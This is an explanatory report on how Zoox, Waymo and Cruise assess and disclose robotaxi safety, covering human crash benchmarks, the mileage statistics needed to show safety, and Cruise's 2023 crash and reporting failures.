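Zoox compares its total with a human benchmark built from federal data. The sources are NHTSA's sample of police-reported crashes, its national count of fatal crashes, federal estimates of miles driven, and SHRP2, a research programme that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. Zoox separates the data by road speed, then weights it to match the mix of roads in the robotaxi's ODD.

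To continue the invented example, suppose human drivers have 6 collisions per million miles on 25 mph streets and 4 on 45 mph roads. If the robotaxi drives 60% of its miles on the slower streets and the rest on the faster roads, the benchmark is 5.2 collisions per million miles. The robotaxi's rate of 3 is 42% lower. The robotaxi would pass if Zoox required 20% fewer collisions than human drivers have, but fail if Zoox required half as many.

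Adjusting for road speed makes the comparison much fairer than using a national average, but other differences also matter. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe research on a robotaxi service that spread across San Francisco. As its driving shifted to denser and more dangerous districts, the crash rate expected of human drivers in the same places rose to more than 30% above the county's average. A benchmark not adjusted for location would be too strict for a robotaxi downtown and too lenient for one in quiet neighbourhoods.

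The cars and drivers also differ. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that an average human benchmark includes impaired drivers and 12-year-old cars without modern safety features. A new vehicle could beat that average because of its automatic braking, even if its self-driving software made it less safe than it would be with a person at the wheel. Nobody can test this directly on Zoox's robotaxi because a person can't drive it, but comparing it with sober drivers in recent cars would be more demanding.

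This process ends with the safety clearance decision. Zoox updates the safety case before each safety-relevant change and checks the combined CIF against its targets. It also checks the ISO 26262 requirements and tracks near misses, traffic-rule violations and other measures, because it accepts that CIF alone is not enough.

### What Zoox published and what it withheld

Waymo had described its own method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), but Hommes believed that no other developer added up the risk across hardware, software and operations.

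Axios compared the publication to showing one's work on a maths problem. It said the framework gives regulators and academics something concrete to examine, but rests on Zoox's own assumptions and is not an independent certification. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) called the engineering "specific enough to argue with" and singled out the collision checker as unusual. It also noted that Zoox had recalled all 105 of its robotaxis over the fire-scene incident three weeks earlier.

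The Next Web's main criticism was that Zoox withheld the answer. The company aims to be "significantly safer" than a human driver but doesn't say how much safer, and it doesn't publish the CIF its fleet currently achieves. As the invented example shows, the same robotaxi can pass or fail depending on how much safer than a human driver it must be. Outsiders can therefore criticise the method, but they can't check how demanding Zoox's standard is or whether the company has met it.

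Hommes told Axios that Zoox chose analysis "rather than just driving a lot of miles" because its vehicle has no human controls. Waymo could put a person behind the wheel for millions of miles before it removed the driver, but Zoox could not do that in its robotaxi. This is a good reason for testing the vehicle differently, but a weaker one for having few miles on the software, because Zoox can run the software in its Highlanders with a driver on board. The Next Web said more bluntly that Zoox uses the analytical approach because it lacks the mileage.

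### What 3 million miles can show

Zoox started with a small fleet and regularly compared its performance on the road with the calculated predictions. Hommes said that 3 million miles of driving had given the company "quite a high confidence" in those predictions. Whether that confidence is justified depends on the prediction.

Three million miles is far too little driving to measure a fleet's death rate. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, put the US rate for 2024 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about 0.036 deaths over 3 million miles. A fleet of average human drivers would almost certainly drive that far without killing anyone, and so would a fleet several times more dangerous.

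If deaths occur independently at a rate *r* per mile, the probability of none in *n* miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. Three million miles without a death therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one death per million miles, about 83 times the human rate. This doesn't suggest that Zoox's robotaxi is anywhere near that dangerous.

Zoox would need about 250 million miles without a death to show by the same method that its robotaxi is at least as safe as human drivers. One death would raise that to about 395 million. Showing that the robotaxi is twice as safe would take 500 million miles without a death. These figures hold only if Zoox doesn't update the software during those miles.

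Injuries are more common, but still too rare to help much as a measure of safety. Levinson's 2017 figure of more than a million injuries a year works out to roughly one every 3 million miles, or somewhat more often. A fleet that drove 3 million miles without injuring anyone could have been lucky.

Hommes's claim is most plausible for collisions, which would provide a useful but fairly rough check on a simulator. If Zoox had predicted one collision per 333,000 miles, as in the invented example, it would expect nine in 3 million miles. If that prediction were right, eighteen or more would happen by chance only about one time in 200, so that many would be strong evidence against it. Exactly nine would support the prediction, but the 95% range would run from about one collision per 176,000 miles to one per 729,000.

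An accurate estimate of collisions does not guarantee an accurate estimate of deaths either. Koopman and Widen agree that data on minor crashes become informative sooner, but they doubt how well such data predict fatal ones. This is partly because every car runs the same software, so a faulty update or a city-wide power cut could cause a cluster of serious crashes. A calculation that treats crashes as independent would not anticipate this.

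The robotaxis probably drove the 3 million miles, though Hommes didn't specify the vehicles in the Axios interview. Zoox had only just passed 1 million autonomous miles in December 2025, and Masters of Scale later credited it with more than 2 million driverless miles on US public roads. Those driverless miles must come from the robotaxis, because the Highlanders carry a human driver, and a total of 3 million by August is consistent with that growth.

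The Next Web reports that NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode by March 2026. It doesn't separate robotaxis from test cars, so the count can't be compared with that mileage. Zoox could make the comparison possible by publishing collisions and miles for the robotaxi alone, alongside its earlier predictions.

### Risks that an average can hide

Philip Koopman, who specializes in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to relying on an overall rate even when it is accurate. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that every car in the US becomes autonomous and annual road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked school crossings, hit by cars that were speeding and had run a red light. He expects that the public would not accept this result despite the lower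 death toll, and he thinks it would be right not to.

Koopman chose an extreme example to show that, with a single number, a gain for one group can cancel out a loss for another. If robotaxis protected their riders better but hit more pedestrians, total deaths could fall while walking became more dangerous. He would therefore make a developer meet each of several requirements, however well it did on the others. These include causing no more harm overall than human drivers, not substantially increasing the risk to any identifiable group, and not breaking traffic rules without justification.

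Zoox partly agrees. CIF includes harm to pedestrians and cyclists but combines it with harm to everyone else. The company therefore keeps a separate test set of rare situations in which a collision is hard to avoid, especially ones involving people outside the vehicle. To pass, the robotaxi must do at least as well in simulation as "nominal human drivers".

The invented example shows why this is necessary. Suppose the robotaxi always hits a child who runs out from behind a parked bus, and meets that situation once in 50 million miles. The collision rate rises only from 3 to 3.02 per million miles, and the distance between collisions falls from about 333,000 miles to 331,000. The estimate for deaths would rise more sharply, but only if the simulations included the situation at the right frequency. A dedicated test of the situation would expose the fault immediately.

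The test set addresses Koopman's concerns only partly, because it can include only the situations that Zoox thinks to put in it. It also tests particular manoeuvres, so passing it doesn't show that cyclists as a group are at least as safe around Zoox's robotaxis as around human drivers. To show that, Zoox would need to compare injury rates for each group of road users. Some of the problems on Koopman's list, such as interfering at an emergency scene, don't involve a collision. The Zoox robotaxi that drove into the fire scene in Las Vegas hit nobody, so the event would not have counted as a collision, an injury or a death.

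### Levinson on expanding slowly

In remarks reported in early December 2026, Levinson argued that being first is not necessarily an advantage in robotaxis, according to CFi.CN's *Zoox创始人：Robotaxi竞赛后发优势更显著* (2026), a Chinese-language summary. He said a company needs thousands of vehicles to make a profit, but the more miles they drive, the more likely an accident becomes, and an accident can damage public trust or lead to tighter regulation. A later entrant can learn from its rivals' difficulties.

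The summary gives Waymo as the example. Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that California had barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November after they entered construction zones, and that Waymo then paused its freeway rides in every market.

Levinson's point about mileage holds even if the crash rate never changes. If Zoox deployed 2,500 robotaxis, the most its exemption allows in one year, and each drove 40,000 miles annually, the fleet would cover 100 million miles a year. At the hypothetical rate of 3 collisions per million miles, it would have 300 a year.

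Zoox is still far from that size. CFi.CN reports that it has fewer than 100 vehicles in six markets, with a true commercial service only in Las Vegas. The company plans to meet its own standards for safety, reliability and customer experience before it expands paid service. It expects to enlarge its San Francisco fleet considerably within months but not to charge fares there until early to mid-2027. *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica* (Hall, 2026) reports that the robotaxi began driving in Santa Monica in November and that Zoox is offering rides to employees first.

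This caution limits the harm a mistaken safety estimate could do, but it also delays the evidence needed to detect the mistake. Zoox added about 2 million miles between December 2025 and August 2026, or roughly 3 million a year. At that rate it would need more than 80 years to reach 250 million miles, while the hypothetical fleet of 2,500 would need about two and a half years.

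## How the reports of Waymo and Cruise compare

Waymo publishes crash figures for the miles its cars have driven with no human driver, which reached 271.3 million by June 2026. Zoox would need more than 80 years at its recent pace to drive that far. Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), also published collision data. It told the public more about its results than Zoox has, but after its worst crash it failed to tell regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

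### How Waymo decides a car is ready

Like Zoox, Waymo began with a self-assessment, a 2017 report on NHTSA's twelve elements that Consumer Watchdog compared to a marketing brochure. In October 2020, the month it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Waymo published two papers with more substance. Its *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* introduces both.

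*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains how Waymo judges whether a car is ready to drive without a human. Engineers examine the hardware, the driving software and the operations around the car, which are roughly the three domains in Zoox's 2026 framework.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven in Arizona with a trained operator at the wheel and 65,000 miles without one. Waymo listed every contact, however slight. It also simulated what would have happened if operators had not taken control when they did. This is more informative than a disengagement rate, which counts a nervous operator's takeover the same as one that prevented a crash. Like Zoox's estimates, though, the simulated results depend on how realistic the simulation is.

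In their 2023 paper on Waymo's safety case, Favarò and colleagues make "absence of unreasonable risk" the claim that Waymo must prove. Risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the ISO definition they use, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by "valid societal moral concepts". This standard is broader than being safer than a human driver. If a robotaxi crashed half as often as people do but regularly drove past stopped school buses, most people would still call the risk unreasonable.

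A developer makes such a broad claim testable by setting acceptance criteria, which define what is acceptable in a particular respect, and validation targets, which are the values the evidence has to reach. Favarò and colleagues call the paper "a methods paper, not a results paper", and it doesn't include Waymo's results.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before a release. One compares predicted collisions per million miles with a human benchmark, much as Zoox does with CIF. Another measures how well the software avoids collisions when other road users create the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes this test, in which Waymo runs the candidate software through simulated conflicts and scores it on collisions and serious injuries. Waymo compares the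 results with those of a modeled driver who is unimpaired and watching the road, a more demanding standard than the average driver.

Other criteria cover cybersecurity, traffic rules, pedestrians and cyclists, and cars that stop where they obstruct traffic. The obstruction criterion could cover a robotaxi that blocks a fire scene, but Zoox's CIF would not.

Waymo doesn't publish its pass marks either. Favarò and colleagues leave out targets and say that the industry and regulators need to agree first on which measures to use and then on minimum benchmarks. They refer readers to other papers for how Waymo sets some of its targets, but an outsider still can't work out what combination of scores would block a Waymo release.

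### Does anyone else add up the risk?

Hommes told Axios that only Zoox adds up the total risk. He is right about Waymo. Favarò and colleagues write that a fully quantitative total from such different sources of harm "is not currently achievable", so Waymo weighs the twelve sets of evidence together. Like Zoox, Waymo examines hardware, software and operations, and it has done so publicly since 2020. Aurora and Gatik both published safety case frameworks before Zoox did.

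The claim is harder to check for the whole industry. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW approved a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The system is a feature of a car with a person in the driver's seat, so BMW had no robotaxi service to include.

Waymo's position is also an objection to Zoox's method. In the earlier invented example, operating errors cause 0.25 of the robotaxi's 3 collisions per million miles. If Zoox had underestimated those errors fourfold, the true total would be 3.75, and the robotaxi would be 28% safer than the human benchmark instead of 42%. A single total can therefore look more precise than its weakest part. But it leaves managers less room than twelve separate judgements would to decide that a borderline release is good enough.

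### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's first large comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers covered 7.1 million miles. It found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo then repeated the comparison over eight times as many miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and four colleagues at Waymo.

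A study sorted the crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA over 56.7 million miles into eleven types. It calculated human crash rates for the places where Waymo operates, using police records and state mileage estimates. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than human drivers.

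Such results depend on how the researchers match the two sets of data. A collision between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the human crash rate would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is. Waymo uses the crashed-vehicle rate, leaves out freeways, and weights the human data towards the districts where its cars drive most.

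It also raises the human injury benchmark because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, 82% below the adjusted benchmark of 3.77. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

The reductions vary a lot by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 intersection crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, only 48% fewer than the 169 human drivers would have had. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, saying it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. It also combines results from many software versions, so a worse new release could take a while to affect the average.

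Researchers can download the mileage for each city and a list of crashes with federal report numbers to look up individual cases and redo the calculation, but Zoox publishes no comparable data.

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, published its own analysis of crash reports from 2021 to 2024. According to the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it removed duplicates and kept only crashes that a person would ordinarily report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. For injury crashes the overall reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. The institute had to rely on Waymo for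 the mileage.

IIHS also found 50 such crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, but it couldn't calculate rates for either company because only Waymo supplied driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA. Researchers can use this comparison to see which kinds of crash are unusually common among robotaxis, but not how often robotaxis crash.

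The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, has partly answered Koopman and Widen's objection that a benchmark based on the average human driver includes old cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers of recent models and 92% fewer than drivers overall.

None of these comparisons would count a car that gets in the way without a collision. The Verge Today reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and that such incidents rarely appear in the federal data. Waymo says an independent auditor found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice, but the audit didn't cover Waymo's crash statistics or safety case.

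### Cruise's reports

In its 2018 self-assessment for Cruise, GM covered all twelve NHTSA elements and set two safety thresholds. The car had to operate safely despite any single malfunction or plausible pair of malfunctions, and it had to demonstrate safe driving through "a statistically meaningful experience". GM gave no number for either threshold. To show why the location of test miles matters, it reported that for every 1,000 autonomous miles, its cars used the opposing lane to pass something 422 times in San Francisco and 17 times in the Phoenix suburbs.

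Cruise's 2022 report described a system for employees to raise safety concerns and a review board of outside experts, according to The Robot Report. Cruise later called its report the industry's "most comprehensive and transparent report of its kind".

In 2023, Cruise reported 36 collisions in its first million driverless miles, nearly all of them driven in San Francisco, and published a catalogue of the collisions. One caused a reported injury. Cruise's benchmark came from instruments in the cars of human ride-hail drivers, who covered 5.6 million miles in the same city between 2016 and 2018. This is an advantage over Waymo's benchmark, because instruments can record minor bumps that are never reported to the police.

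Cruise first said its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human ridehail drivers. Its research partners then settled on a human rate of 64.9 crashes per million miles, given in Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*. Cruise raised its figure to 65% after that, PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* reports. Thirty-six collisions in a million miles would be only 45% below the human rate, so the 65% figure implies that Cruise counted about 23. Cruise had tried to exclude contacts too slight to have registered in the human data, which is reasonable but moved the result by 20 percentage points.

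Cruise's claim of 74% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury is based on about three events, compared with about 12 expected from the benchmark. With so few events, the 95% range is from 25% to 95% fewer. Cruise also claimed 94% fewer collisions in which its car was the main contributor, but it judged for itself how much its cars contributed and assumed that human drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes.

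The benchmark was not fully independent. A GM subsidiary owned many of the cars, Cruise developed the statistical model, and the lead author, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, was on the review board described in Cruise's 2022 report. Officials of the City and County of San Francisco thought it was too early for any such comparison. In their *Supplemental Comments & Updated Recommendations* (2023), they told NHTSA that driverless cars had driven too few miles, and that crash rates didn't reflect problems such as Cruise cars obstructing emergency responders.

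### The crash of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, dragging her about 20 feet.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The company met that day with NHTSA, the California Department of Motor Vehicles and the mayor's office, among others, and played or tried to play a video of the crash. In three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. Cruise had also given journalists an account that blamed the human driver, and didn't add the dragging to that account after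 learning about it.

These findings come from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct. Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024. The firm interviewed 88 people and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead them. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and GM, and that the firm's report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions.

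California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and the company stopped driving nationwide. Its chief executive left, and nine other executives left in December. In 2024 Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities commission and agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. This was more serious than anything Quinn Emanuel had found. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work a month later.

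A reader of Cruise's 2022 report or its catalogue of collisions could not have predicted this. A company chooses what goes into a safety report and has months to write it, but after a serious crash it has hours to volunteer facts that could shut it down. Zoox's record of disclosure is mixed. Its recall report on the fallen e-scooter rider was plain, but its statement to California about certification was easy to misread.

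### Openness across the companies

| | Zoox | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method described | Safety case framework (2026) | Readiness methods (2020), safety case (2023), release criteria (2025) | Safety reports (2018, 2022) |
| Numerical target published | No (August 2026) | Not in its release criteria (2025) | No, thresholds in words (2018) |
| Outcome data published | Total mileage, no crash rate (August 2026) | Crash rates by severity, city and type (to June 2026) | Collisions compared with ride-hail drivers (2023) |
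| Data downloadable | No (August 2026) | Yes, mileage and crash list (to June 2026) | Catalogue of 36 collisions (2023) |
| Outside review | No independent certification of the framework (August 2026) | Peer-reviewed studies (2024, 2025), IIHS (2026), audit of remote assistance only (by 2026) | Review board (2022), university benchmark (2023), crash reviews (2024) |
| Miles behind the claim | 3 million (August 2026) | 271.3 million driverless (June 2026) | 1 million driverless (February 2023) |

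When Zoox opened in San Francisco in November 2025, ConsumerAffairs wrote that "the safety gulf between the companies remains wide". Its evidence was mostly that Zoox had disclosed little compared with Waymo. That is a fair criticism of Zoox's openness, but missing data can't show that its robotaxis are less safe. The article advised readers comparing robotaxis to look for published mileage and crash types, and to ask what each company discloses after an incident.

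Waymo has been no more open than Zoox about how often remote staff step in to advise its cars. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies, including both of them, 14 questions about these staff. All seven refused to say how often they step in, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo was the only one with remote assistants overseas. They made up half of its remote workforce, and Waymo didn't require them to hold a US driver's licence.

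Zoox disclosed more about communication delays than several rivals did. It gave a worst-case figure of 333 milliseconds, during which a car at 25 mph travels about 3.7 metres. Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case. The figures Markey's office reports for Waymo are averages of 150 milliseconds for US staff and 250 for overseas staff.

Zoox also told Senator Markey that its robotaxi would not act on outdated guidance that conflicted with reality or was unsafe. His office doubted such assurances because federal investigators had found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. Knowing how often the robotaxis receive remote help would make it easier to judge how much depends on these safeguards. Zoox already had to give NHTSA that information every month under its 2025 exemption.
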